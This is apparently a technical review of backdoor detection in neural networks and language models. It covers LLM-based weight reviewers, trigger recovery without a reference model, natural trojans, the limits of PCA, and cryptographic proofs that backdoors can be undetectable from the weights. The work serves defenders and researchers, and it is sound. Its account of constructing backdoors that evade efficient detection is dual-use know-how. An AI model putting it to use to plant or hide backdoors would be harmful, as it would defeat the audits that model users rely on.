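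The clean models trained on ".invalid" addresses are more a test of the summary than of the reviewer. Only 2 of 736 summaries of these models contained any form of the word "invalid", so the reviewer rarely had to decide whether it was harmless. The reference model already wrote ".invalid" addresses when asked, which probably explains why training on them so rarely showed up in the summaries. Together with the first four rows of Petrowitsch and colleagues' table, this suggests that new outputs are a better sign of a backdoor than phrases the model has learned to recognise.

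The models with harmless hidden rules are a more direct test of the reviewer. When the project name appeared, these models renamed a variable or added a harmless header to a request. Twelve of the 16 summaries contained a word from the rule. In four reviews, the first finding was about the harmless rule, but the reviewer put the probability of a security problem at 10% or less. The reviewer could therefore sometimes detect a narrow change and correctly judge it harmless. With only 16 models, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

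Most of the errors on the main backdoor came from weak evidence. Five of the seven backdoored models the reviewer missed had the lowest poisoning rate, 4%. In most of its false alarms, the reviewer blamed an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", that seemed to replace part of an address. It flagged seven ordinary clean models, and flagged five of them again when the brief allowed a change of server, so rereading the same summary is not an independent test. At these error rates, if 1 model in 1,000 had this backdoor, about 4% of alarms would be right.

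The method was much less reliable on other backdoors. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character. Bulut also asked another language model to propose hidden rules, and the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful rules and 1 of 13 with harmless ones. The reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention matrices and so left one of the summary's two tables empty.

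A simple script that looked for new words in addresses also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 ordinary clean ones. Across all the main comparisons, the language model averaged 92.8% accuracy and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading the weights. Bulut compared the reference and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on the six example tasks, none of which contained the trigger. Given a summary of these differences, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters.

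### Without a reference model

All these methods need the reference model, which an examiner may not have. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test what an examiner can recover without a reference model. The examiner has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or have the training data.

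None of the three approaches that Hughes and colleagues tried is weight-only:

- **Token look-up** runs the model on about 150 prompts with each of some 24,000 tokens added, and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears.
- **Gradient search** repeatedly runs the model and adjusts a short string to make the behaviour more likely.
- **Curvature analysis** runs the model and measures how strongly changes to the input alter the weights' influence on the behaviour.

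Token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real examiner would not know where to insert the candidates, and could not try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion two-token phrases.

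Gradient search never recovered a trigger. It found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training without any planted backdoor. Token look-up had the same problem with some models, because other tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In one Llama model with eight billion parameters, the median non-trigger token produced it 53% of the time. In a safety classifier based on Qwen, 97% of random tokens produced it, so the planted trigger's top rank was not evidence of a backdoor.

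Hughes and colleagues used curvature to help separate triggers from jailbreaks. They divided each token's curvature by the curvature without that token. Keeping only tokens with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, they give a cut-off of 0.70 when describing the method, so the 0.80 threshold needs testing on new models.

A trigger that works may not be the one the attacker planted. One model trained on phrases that referred to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. Because these other triggers also work, an examiner can find the backdoor more easily but may have more trouble identifying the planted trigger.

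On four general tests, the backdoored models' average accuracy was within about 2.5% of the average for clean models fine-tuned in the same way. On one of these tests, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, accuracy changed by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but they measured them against matching clean models, which the examiner in their scenario doesn't have.

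### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A network can also have a trigger without any tampering. Reese and colleagues report that AI models often develop "natural trojans" by learning incorrect shortcuts from their training data. For example, if almost every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

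TrojAI's evaluators used patch attacks to look for these weaknesses in conventional networks. These attacks search for a small image that changes the network's answer when pasted into a picture. The evaluators also studied natural trojans in large language models. The earlier finding that most planted backdoors have natural counterparts suggests that such weaknesses are common.

Whether a network with a natural trojan counts as clean depends on the definition. If a clean network is one that nobody tampered with, as in the guessing game at the start, this network is clean and flagging it is a false alarm. If a clean network is one with no exploitable trigger, flagging it is correct. The same detector can therefore have very different error rates under the two definitions.

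Suppose that, of 1,000 networks, one has a planted backdoor and 20 others have natural trojans that work just as well. A perfect test for exploitable triggers would flag all 21. All of them would be unsafe to use, but only one, or about 5%, would have been tampered with. A buyer could reject all 21, but would need further evidence, such as the training data or training records, to accuse a supplier of tampering.

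## Does PCA remove the directions in which the networks differ?

A detector's training set usually contains far fewer networks than each network has weights, so researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before training a classifier. A standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which the networks vary most. PCA ignores the labels "clean" and "backdoored", so it can discard the direction that separates the two kinds. The risk depends mainly on how large the separation is compared with ordinary variation between networks.

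### How a backdoor adds to the variance

Suppose a share p of the networks has a backdoor, and the average backdoored network differs from the average clean one by a vector D. Networks of each kind also vary around their own average, because of random seeds, training data and so on. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of this ordinary variation, so that the variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. If both kinds vary in the same way, the covariance of the whole collection is

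Σ_total = Σ + p(1 − p) D Dᵀ.

The second term comes from the labels. Let y be 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. A network's weights are the clean average, plus yD, plus ordinary variation. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so the backdoor adds p(1 − p)|D|² to the variance along D and nothing in directions perpendicular to D.

*Maximum Margin Principal Components* (2017) works through the simple case in which D lies along one of the principal directions of the ordinary variation. If the ordinary variance in that direction is λ, the total variance is λ + p(1 − p)|D|², and PCA keeps the direction only if this total is among the largest. The added term shrinks when either kind of network is rare. It is 0.25|D|² when half the networks have backdoors, but only about 0.01|D|² when one in a hundred does.

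According to the same paper, PCA has worked well in classification because classes usually differ more from each other than their members differ among themselves. That is plausible for photographs of cats and lorries, but it is a much less safe assumption for networks that have all learned the same task equally well and differ only in their response to a rare input.

If D lies at an angle to the principal directions, PCA may mix the backdoor with ordinary variation. According to *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021), the first component is the best direction for separating two groups if and only if D lies along a principal direction of the ordinary variation and the total variance along that direction is larger than along every other.

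### An example with two weights

In a toy example, each network has only two weights, and half of the networks are backdoored. Within both the clean and backdoored groups, the first weight has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The backdoor raises the second weight by 1 on average and does not change the first.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
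| Ordinary variance | 100 | 0.01 |
| Variance added by the backdoor | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 100 | 0.26 |
| Share of all variance | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Separation between the two kinds | none | 10 standard deviations |

An examiner who keeps one component keeps 99.7% of the variance but can't tell backdoored networks from clean ones better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). On the discarded component, a threshold halfway between the clean and backdoored averages is five standard deviations from each, so it would misclassify about three networks in ten million.

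PCA would rank the second weight first only if the backdoor raised it by about 20, or 200 standard deviations. Rules such as "keep enough components for 95% of the variance" therefore don't prevent PCA from discarding the direction in which backdoored and clean networks differ. They ensure only that the examiner can reconstruct the weights fairly accurately.

PCA can also help. If both weights had an ordinary standard deviation of 0.1, the second weight would have a total variance of 0.26 and the first only 0.01. PCA would then rank the backdoor direction first, and dropping the other component would remove only noise.

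### Standardising and Fisher's discriminant

A common precaution is to divide each weight by its standard deviation across all the networks. In the example, both weights then have a variance of 1, so the first no longer dominates. But if two standardised weights are even slightly correlated, their principal components lie along the diagonals and depend equally on both weights, so neither component isolates the second weight. Keeping one component separates the backdoored and clean networks by about 1.9 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.91.

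Dividing by the standard deviation among clean networks works better. The first weight then has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 26, so PCA ranks the backdoor's direction first. This requires some networks known to be clean, but none known to be backdoored.

Neither version helps if the ordinary variation involves many weights at once. Suppose the two weights rise and fall together, so that the large variation is along their sum, and the backdoor changes only their difference. Both weights have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it changes the scale but not the directions. The first component is still the sum, with 99.7% of the variance.

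The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a method in 1936 that uses the labels. As the course notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) describe it, Fisher's linear discriminant looks for a direction in which the two class averages are far apart and each class varies little. It maximises

(v·D)² / (vᵀΣv),

and the best direction is Σ⁻¹D. In the two-weight example, Σ⁻¹ multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01 and the second by 100. D is (0, 1), so the answer is (0, 100), which uses the second weight alone. The ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, the square of the ten standard deviations. Fisher's method also finds the right direction when the weights rise and fall together, because Σ records how they vary jointly.

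Σ is hard to estimate. With 100 networks of a million weights each, the estimate has zero variance in almost every direction and so has no inverse. There is a direction in which all 50 clean networks fall on one point and all 50 backdoored networks on another, but such a direction would also exist if the labels were assigned at random, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

Researchers therefore need to reduce the number of dimensions or constrain the classifier. PCA reduces the dimensions without using labels. Huster and colleagues instead kept the individual weights that best separated labelled networks. In the two-weight example, this would keep the second weight and drop the first. But *Large-Sample Properties* shows that PCA can estimate the separating direction far more precisely than Fisher's method, which uses labels, when the groups are far apart and the ordinary variation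 is equal in every direction.

### Keeping every component

Keeping all N − 1 principal components of a collection of N networks preserves the distance between any two of them, so PCA loses no information about how those networks differ. It can lose information when the examiner keeps fewer components or projects a new network onto components computed from the original N.

The second kind of loss can be severe. Suppose 400 clean networks each have a million independently varying weights. Together, the networks span only 399 of the million directions. If a backdoor shifts a new network's weights by 50 standard deviations in an unrelated direction, only about one standard deviation of the shift survives the projection. An examiner who computes components from clean networks alone may thus discard almost the entire backdoor, even while keeping every component. The rest of the shift is in the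 part of the new network that the components can't reconstruct. The examiner could measure that part's length, but in the earlier million-weight example, length alone separated backdoored from clean networks by only 1.8 standard deviations.

If the collection contains backdoored networks with the same shift, its principal components capture some of that shift. Projecting a new network onto all of these components then doesn't change the predictions of many linear classifiers. For example, standard logistic regression software usually penalises the squared size of the coefficients. With this penalty, the coefficients are always a linear combination of the training networks' weights, so removing the part of a new network outside their span has no effect on the prediction.

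Permutation symmetry adds another problem for networks trained from random starts. When a backdoor changes one unit in a layer of 512, the shift in the average network is spread over all 512 positions. This shift is about 23 times shorter than the change to the unit, and the variance it adds along D is 512 times smaller. The examiner needs to align or sort the units before PCA has much chance of finding a common shift.

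### A hidden direction of extra variance

Backdoored and clean networks can have the same average weights. If all backdoors move the weights along the same line, but half move them one way and half the other, the two averages are equal and a classifier that compares them finds no difference. The backdoored networks still vary more along that line. PCA identifies directions of high variance, so it might seem well suited to finding the line.

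Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model. The data are Gaussian in n dimensions, with variance 1 + s along a hidden direction v and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The covariance matrix is I + s vvᵀ, where s is the strength of the spike. With unlimited data, the first principal component would be v, however weak the spike.

With only N samples, some directions look more variable than they are. If there is no spike, the largest variance that PCA finds in a large sample is about (1 + √(n/N))², although the true variance is 1 everywhere. A weak spike doesn't stand out against this. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest sample variance separates from the rest only if

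s > √(n/N).

Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, analysed real-valued Gaussian data and found that the sample variance for a spike above the threshold is approximately normally distributed. The threshold also holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian data and when there are more dimensions than samples, which is almost always the case with networks.

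Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that PCA recovers the whole direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the squared overlap between v and the first component, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between them. Writing γ for n/N, it is

(1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

above the threshold, and it tends to zero at or below it.

With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples, γ is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5. At strength 1, the squared overlap is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, so the first component is about 39 degrees from the hidden direction.

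| Strength s | True variance along v | Largest sample variance | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |

At strength 0.4, the first component points in an essentially random direction, but an examiner who knew v could still detect the spike by measuring the variance along v. With 4,000 samples, that measurement has a standard error of about 0.022, so an excess of 0.4 would be about 18 standard errors. PCA fails here because it searches every direction at once. An examiner who knows that only a few of v's entries are non-zero has fewer directions to search, though the search may still take too long to be practical.

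For whole networks, the threshold is very high. With 100 networks of a million weights each, it is √10,000, or 100, so PCA would begin to detect a backdoor's direction only if the backdoor made the variance along it more than 101 times the ordinary variance. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would take four million networks.

A shift in the average can also cross this threshold, because it adds p(1 − p)|D|² to the variance. In the earlier example with 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the shift was 50 standard deviations long, so its strength is 0.25 × 2,500 = 625, well above the threshold of 100. The squared overlap is only about 0.06, but the first component still separates new clean and backdoored networks by about 12 standard deviations, at least as much as subtracting the labelled averages did.

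PCA does worse than the labelled averages when the shift is smaller or the networks are larger. A shift of 20 standard deviations is exactly at the threshold, so PCA finds nothing, but the labelled averages separate new networks by two standard deviations, an AUC of 0.92. For networks with a billion weights, the threshold is about 3,200. PCA would miss the original 50-standard-deviation shift, and the labelled averages would barely detect it.

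### Directions that many models share

PCA's task is easy in the spiked model because the ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. In real networks, a few directions often account for most of that variation. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers, 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. They argue that models with the same architecture tend to use the same few directions in each layer, even when trained on different tasks. For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information.

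Their method analyzes each layer separately rather than treating each network as one point. It stacks the layer's weight matrices from all the models, subtracts their average, and uses SVD to find the directions in the layer's input or output space that account for most of the variation. Each model keeps its own coefficients for combining these directions, so a backdoor can survive even if only one model has it, provided the shared directions can express it.

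To test how much the shared directions preserve, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt vision transformers from only 16 such directions per layer, excluding the first and last layers from the analysis. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models used to find the directions, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models that weren't. When the researchers rebuilt Mistral adapters from the leftover directions, the adapters performed far worse.

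The leftover directions are thus poor at the ordinary task, but a backdoor could still depend on them. Kaushik and colleagues measured ordinary performance, not attack success rates, and clean accuracy doesn't show whether a backdoor survives the projection. In the toy road-sign classifier, setting the trigger unit's output weight to zero removed the backdoor without changing the answer to any ordinary picture. A projection could likewise remove a real backdoor or leave it intact, with little effect on clean accuracy either way.

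The researchers rebuilt five ResNet-50 image classifiers from shared directions. Accuracy on satellite images fell only from 98.96% to 98.83%, but accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell from 93.5% to 83.8%. They acknowledge that five networks are too few to estimate the shared directions well. Even so, a projection can preserve one skill almost perfectly while damaging another, and it might do either to a network's response to a trigger.

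PCA's choice of directions can also be unstable. Kaushik and colleagues use a standard bound on the error in the kept subspace, and this bound grows as the variance of the last direction kept approaches that of the first one dropped. If the two variances are nearly equal, adding a few networks to the collection may change which directions PCA keeps. A backdoor whose direction is near the cut-off could then be visible in only some collections.

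### Detectors that use PCA

PCA is not a standard part of weight-only detection. The weight-analysis chapter of the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists four families of features: simple statistics, singular values, measures of the training error's curvature, and the weights themselves. The list doesn't include PCA across networks. A few detectors use PCA, but in different ways.

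*Trojan AI Detection* (Armstrong, Hartley and colleagues, 2023), a student project at the University of California San Diego, comes closest to the method in the two-weight example. The students worked with 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI's first round, half of them backdoored. They reduced each layer to 30 components. Their poster specifies kernel PCA, a variant that first transforms the data so that components can follow curved patterns. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA) and trained a classifier on the result. It was 84% accurate and took two seconds per network, compared with about 400 seconds for the leading TrojAI detectors.

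ICA looks for statistically independent components, in practice by finding directions in which the data are far from a bell curve. In the two-weight example, the second weight has two narrow, widely separated peaks, so ICA could pick it out without labels. But running PCA first and keeping only one component discards the second weight, so ICA can no longer find it.

The project's detection accuracy is well above chance, so PCA didn't remove every difference between clean and backdoored networks, though it may have removed some. Armstrong and colleagues planned to compare PCA with a version of Fisher's method, but they don't report results from that comparison or from a detector without dimensionality reduction. They also don't report whether the clean and backdoored networks were equally accurate at their task.

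Another detector kept enough components for 95% of the variance and still separated its test networks perfectly. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel fine-tuned 30 clean and 22 backdoored face-recognition networks from the same pretrained weights. The backdoors let one person pass as another. They examined one layer's 512-by-1,792 weight matrix, treating each row or column as a data point. They computed the components from 18 of the clean networks, which reduced vectors of 512 numbers to 76 and those of 1,792 to 297. They then used a statistical model of the clean vectors to score the other 12 clean networks and the 22 backdoored ones, with an AUC of 1.0 for both rows and columns.

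This shows that PCA can preserve the differences a backdoor causes even when fitted only to clean networks. Treating rows and columns as data points probably helps, because 18 networks provide 32,256 vectors of 512 numbers, whereas treating each network as one point would provide only 18. But the vectors aren't independent. The best statistical model had exactly as many clusters as the layer had vectors, which suggests that each vector ended up nearly the same in every run. The networks' shared starting point would explain this, and networks trained from random starts might not behave the same way.

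Unnervik and Marcel gave the impostor and the victim extra importance when training on poisoned data. If the clean networks were trained without this emphasis, the detector may have picked up part of that difference instead of the backdoor. They also didn't run the experiment without PCA, so we can't tell from it whether the discarded 5% of the variance contained useful information.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

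Hossain and Oates, in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, published a test with and without PCA on the same networks in 2023. They trained 450 digit classifiers, half with a backdoor that made the network read a zero as a nine when a small white patch was present. The two kinds were almost equally good at the ordinary task, with average clean accuracies of 99.02% and 98.85%, and the attack success rate was 99.92%. The detector has four steps:

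1. Project each layer's weights onto random directions, so that every layer becomes a list of 2,000 numbers.
2. Within each network, use PCA to replace the list of layers with a few combinations of layers that hold 90% of the variance.
3. Apply independent vector analysis, a form of ICA that looks for matching components in many datasets at once, with each network as one dataset.
4. Train a classifier on these components.

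After training on 400 networks, the detector reached an AUC of 0.91 on the other 50. The best of four rival methods reached 0.85. On object detectors from TrojAI, the AUC was 0.89. The digit result is further evidence that networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ detectably in their weights. But every backdoored network in that experiment had the same trigger and target, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor.

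Without PCA, the AUC was much lower on both collections. With PCA, it was higher with four components than with two or six for the digit classifiers, and higher with ten than with eight or 15 for the object detectors. Hossain and Oates suggest that too few components lose information and too many include noise. They describe each digit classifier by six layers, so keeping six components discards nothing. The lower AUC with six components than with four therefore suggests that discarding the last two improved detection, though with only 50 test networks a small difference could be due to chance.

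But this PCA is applied within each network, so it finds combinations of layers, not the directions in which networks differ. The improvement shows that PCA can clean up the input to independent vector analysis. It doesn't show whether PCA across networks removes the difference between clean and backdoored ones.

The random projection in the first step may discard more than the PCA does. It keeps only a random part of any backdoor's shift, although unlike PCA it doesn't favour directions with large ordinary variation. Projecting the earlier million-weight example onto 2,000 random directions would reduce the separation along the best direction from 50 standard deviations to about 2.2.

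To deal with the order of the hidden units, Huster and colleagues tested singular vectors, other ways of sorting, and aligning the networks with each other. None reliably did better than simply sorting all the values. This is only weak evidence against PCA, because they give no separate scores for the alternatives and because the singular vectors of one network's matrices are different from the principal components of a collection of networks.

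No published experiment seems to compare the same detector with and without PCA across networks on the same clean and backdoored networks. The 400 clothing classifiers would suit this test because their clean accuracy is equal and sorting has already made them comparable. Researchers could compute the components from the training networks, then train one detector on the first few components, a second on the rest, and a third on all of them. If the second detector did much better than the first on held-out networks, the usual practice of keeping only the first few components would be discarding evidence of the backdoor.

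## Can a backdoor be impossible to find by any efficient test?

For some kinds of neural network, cryptographers have proved that no polynomial-time test can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. For these networks, the proofs rule out every method in the previous sections and any efficient method developed later. When PCA or a trained classifier fails without such a proof, someone may still build a better detector.

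These proofs apply to networks with equal task performance because measuring accuracy on held-out examples is itself an efficient test. If no efficient test can separate backdoored networks from clean ones, their accuracy on clean examples must be almost the same.

### How a proof by reduction works

Researchers can't establish such a result by trying detectors one at a time. They use a reduction, which shows that an efficient detector would also solve a problem that experts believe has no efficient solution. The argument has four steps:

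1. Take an instance of the hard problem. For example, a list of vectors is either pure noise or noise with a faint hidden pattern, and the problem is to say which.
2. Use a fast procedure to turn the list into a network. Pure noise gives a network with the same distribution as a clean one, and the pattern gives a network with the same distribution as a backdoored one.
3. Run the supposed detector on the network.
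4. If the detector answers "backdoored", conclude that the list contains the pattern.

This procedure is right about the list exactly as often as the detector is right about the network. So if no efficient method can solve the problem, no efficient detector can exist. Even a detector that was right only 51% of the time, however large the networks became, would contradict the assumption.

Labelled example networks don't help an examiner find a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The procedures that produce clean and backdoored networks are both fast, so an examiner who knows them can already generate labelled examples. If a classifier trained on those examples could detect the backdoor, then generating the examples, training the classifier and applying it would together be an efficient test.

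A reduction does not rule out that the underlying problem is easy, or that an examiner with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor even if the problem is hard.

### Queries and weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for examiners who can only query a network and for those who can see its weights. They showed that if one-way functions exist, any classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect by sending inputs and observing the answers. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe their existence as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

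The query result does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from such a reader, who might well notice that the network contains something unusual. But even with the complete description of the backdoored network, no efficient procedure can find any input on which it disagrees with the original. An examiner could therefore have good reason to reject a network without being able to show it misbehaving.

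In the stronger, white-box setting, the examiner receives the complete network and the training data. The examiner can also run the network on any input, so a guarantee of undetectability in this setting also applies to an examiner who can only query the network. Only a white-box guarantee limits detection from the weights alone.

### Two small networks with a weight-level guarantee

The weight-level results of Goldwasser and colleagues cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the weights into the hidden layer are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and training does not change them.

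| Hidden units | What training adjusts | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine units, known as random Fourier features | The output weights | Continuous learning with errors |
| ReLU units | The threshold that the average output must pass | Sparse PCA detection |

The researchers prove that the cosine networks have white-box undetectability, the strongest form defined earlier, for every data distribution. They compare the backdoored networks with those the honest algorithm produces from the same data. For the ReLU networks, they give a shorter proof sketch, and the guarantee holds when the parameters are set correctly.

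Continuous learning with errors is the problem of telling which of two processes produced a set of pairs, each consisting of a random vector y and a number z between 0 and 1. In the first process, z is unrelated to y. The second process multiplies y's position along a secret direction by a large constant, adds a little noise and keeps only the fractional part as z. A scaled position of 7.32, for example, gives a z of about 0.32.

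Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient method for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. The result is strong because the quantum algorithm would work on even the hardest lattices. The ReLU result relies on a bolder assumption, that typical random instances of a problem are hard.

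In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested small cosine networks. Clean accuracy was 68.8% with the backdoor and 68.4% without it, and their statistical tests found no difference in the weights. They caution that the hardness results apply as the problem size grows and guarantee nothing at the sizes they used.

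### Sparse PCA as a search problem

Sparse PCA detection is the spiked covariance problem from the previous section with one more condition. The examiner receives N vectors in n dimensions and has to decide which of two distributions produced them:

- pure noise, N(0, I)
- noise with extra variance along a hidden direction, N(0, I + s vvᵀ)

The direction v has length one and only k non-zero entries out of n, and s is the strength of the extra variance. In the ReLU result, each hidden unit's incoming weights count as one vector, so the examiner gets N samples from a network with n inputs and N hidden units.

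The more directions the examiner has to search, the larger the hidden variance must be to be detected. With pure noise, the measured variance along a single direction differs from 1 by roughly 1/√N. Over M unrelated directions, the largest error grows to roughly √((log M)/N), ignoring constant factors, and the hidden variance has to exceed this to stand out.

An examiner with unlimited computing power can try every set of k coordinates. There are at most n^k such sets, so log M is about k log n and the required strength is about √(k log n/N). *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) gives this as the statistical limit, below which no test works.

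A much faster test measures the variance of each coordinate separately. If the hidden direction is spread evenly over its k coordinates, each of their variances rises by only s/k. That rise has to exceed the largest error among the n coordinates, which is about √(log n/N), so the test needs a strength s of about k√(log n/N), or √k times the statistical limit.

For 10,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions, with a hidden direction that has 20 non-zero entries, the approximate thresholds are:

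| What the examiner does | Strength needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the variance along a direction already known | 1/√N | 0.01 |
| Tries every set of 20 coordinates | √(k log n/N) | 0.14 |
| Measures each coordinate's variance separately | k√(log n/N) | 0.61 |
| Uses ordinary PCA | √(n/N) | 1 |

At strengths between roughly 0.14 and 0.61, an exhaustive search can succeed, but it would have to check about 4 × 10^61 sets of coordinates. No known efficient method works throughout this range. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that when k is at most √n and the strength is well below k√(log n/N), no efficient test keeps a fixed advantage over guessing as n grows.

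Statisticians noticed a gap between exhaustive search and efficient tests before they could explain it. In *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), Berthet and Rigollet found that tests based on convex optimisation, a standard way to replace an infeasible search with a tractable problem, needed a stronger signal than exhaustive search. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2015) proved that degree-4 sum-of-squares optimisation, a more powerful method of this kind, doesn't close the gap either.

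### The link to planted cliques

The main evidence that the gap is real comes from the planted clique problem. Flipping a coin for each pair of m points to decide whether to join them produces a random graph. A clique is a group of points in which every pair is joined. The problem is to tell a random graph from one in which someone has also chosen q points and joined every pair of them.

According to *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026), the largest clique in a random graph of m points has about 2 log₂ m points, or about 40 when m is one million. A planted clique of 200 would almost certainly be the only one of its size, so an exhaustive search would find it. But efficient methods need a clique of around √m points, or 1,000 in this case.

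As of September 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √m. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail, including some random local searches, tests based on low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares optimisation. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that every efficient algorithm fails. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, an efficient algorithm could find the largest clique in any graph.

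*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) shows by a reduction that an efficient test for sparse signals too weak for known methods could also be used to detect planted cliques that no known efficient method can detect. An efficient backdoor detector for the ReLU networks could therefore be used to detect such cliques too.

### What this implies for ordinary PCA

Ordinary PCA can quickly find the direction of greatest variance. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) notes that this computation becomes hard when the direction must be sparse. PCA stays fast by ignoring sparsity, but it therefore needs a stronger signal. If the signal from a backdoor in the ReLU networks were below PCA's threshold, PCA would miss it.

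But a failure of PCA doesn't show that a backdoor is computationally undetectable. In the example above, PCA misses a signal of strength 0.8, while an equally simple test, measuring each coordinate's variance, has a good chance of finding it.

PCA fails more completely on continuous learning with errors, where it would find nothing however many samples it had. The vectors y are plain noise, and the pattern lies in how z repeats as y moves along the secret direction. PCA detects only differences in variance, and the variance is practically the same in every direction, with or without the pattern.

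Examining several networks can make a backdoor based on sparse PCA easier to detect if the networks share a hidden direction. An examiner with 100 such networks could pool their hidden units, which would multiply N by 100 and divide every threshold in the table by 10. Comparing many networks from one supplier might therefore reveal a backdoor that is undetectable in any one of them. Pooling wouldn't help with backdoors based on continuous learning with errors, because that assumption already allows the examiner any polynomial number of samples.

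### Extensions to larger networks

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, backdoors can also be undetectable from the weights of a class of larger neural networks and of language models. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA guarantee to already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

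Both extensions compare the backdoored network with an unusual kind of clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in Kalavasis and colleagues' work, even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits, which are deliberately scrambled computations. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge the method far from practical.

Choudhary and colleagues take a clean trained network, add random noise to some of its weights, and use the result as their clean reference. They argue that the noise rarely changes the network's answers, so a sound detector must call the noisy copy clean. Any efficient detector that flagged the backdoored network would flag noisy copies about as often.

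This argument works if the examiner cares only about behaviour. An examiner who has the original network could compare the two sets of weights, see that someone had altered them, and reject the altered network for that reason alone. The theorem implies only that the examiner couldn't efficiently tell whether the alteration was harmless noise or included a backdoor. It doesn't show that the backdoored network could pass for one straight from honest training.

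The networks in the experiments also did not perform equally well. The loss of clean accuracy is given as 1.5 to 8 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 1.5 to 8.5 in its introduction, but the results for the nine set-ups range from 0.2 to 9.1. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For one architecture trained to read house numbers, average accuracy was 94.3% for the noisy copies and 85.2% for the backdoored networks. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would tell most of those networks apart, so the backdoor was not undetectable in that set-up, whatever the theorem implies for ever wider layers. The vision transformers came much closer to equal performance, with losses of 0.2 to 1.4 points.

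The guarantee is also weaker than the one for cosine networks. Choudhary and colleagues prove that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers widen, but don't show how fast. They explain that a guarantee of the usual cryptographic strength is ruled out because sparse PCA has algorithms that are slow but still faster than exponential.

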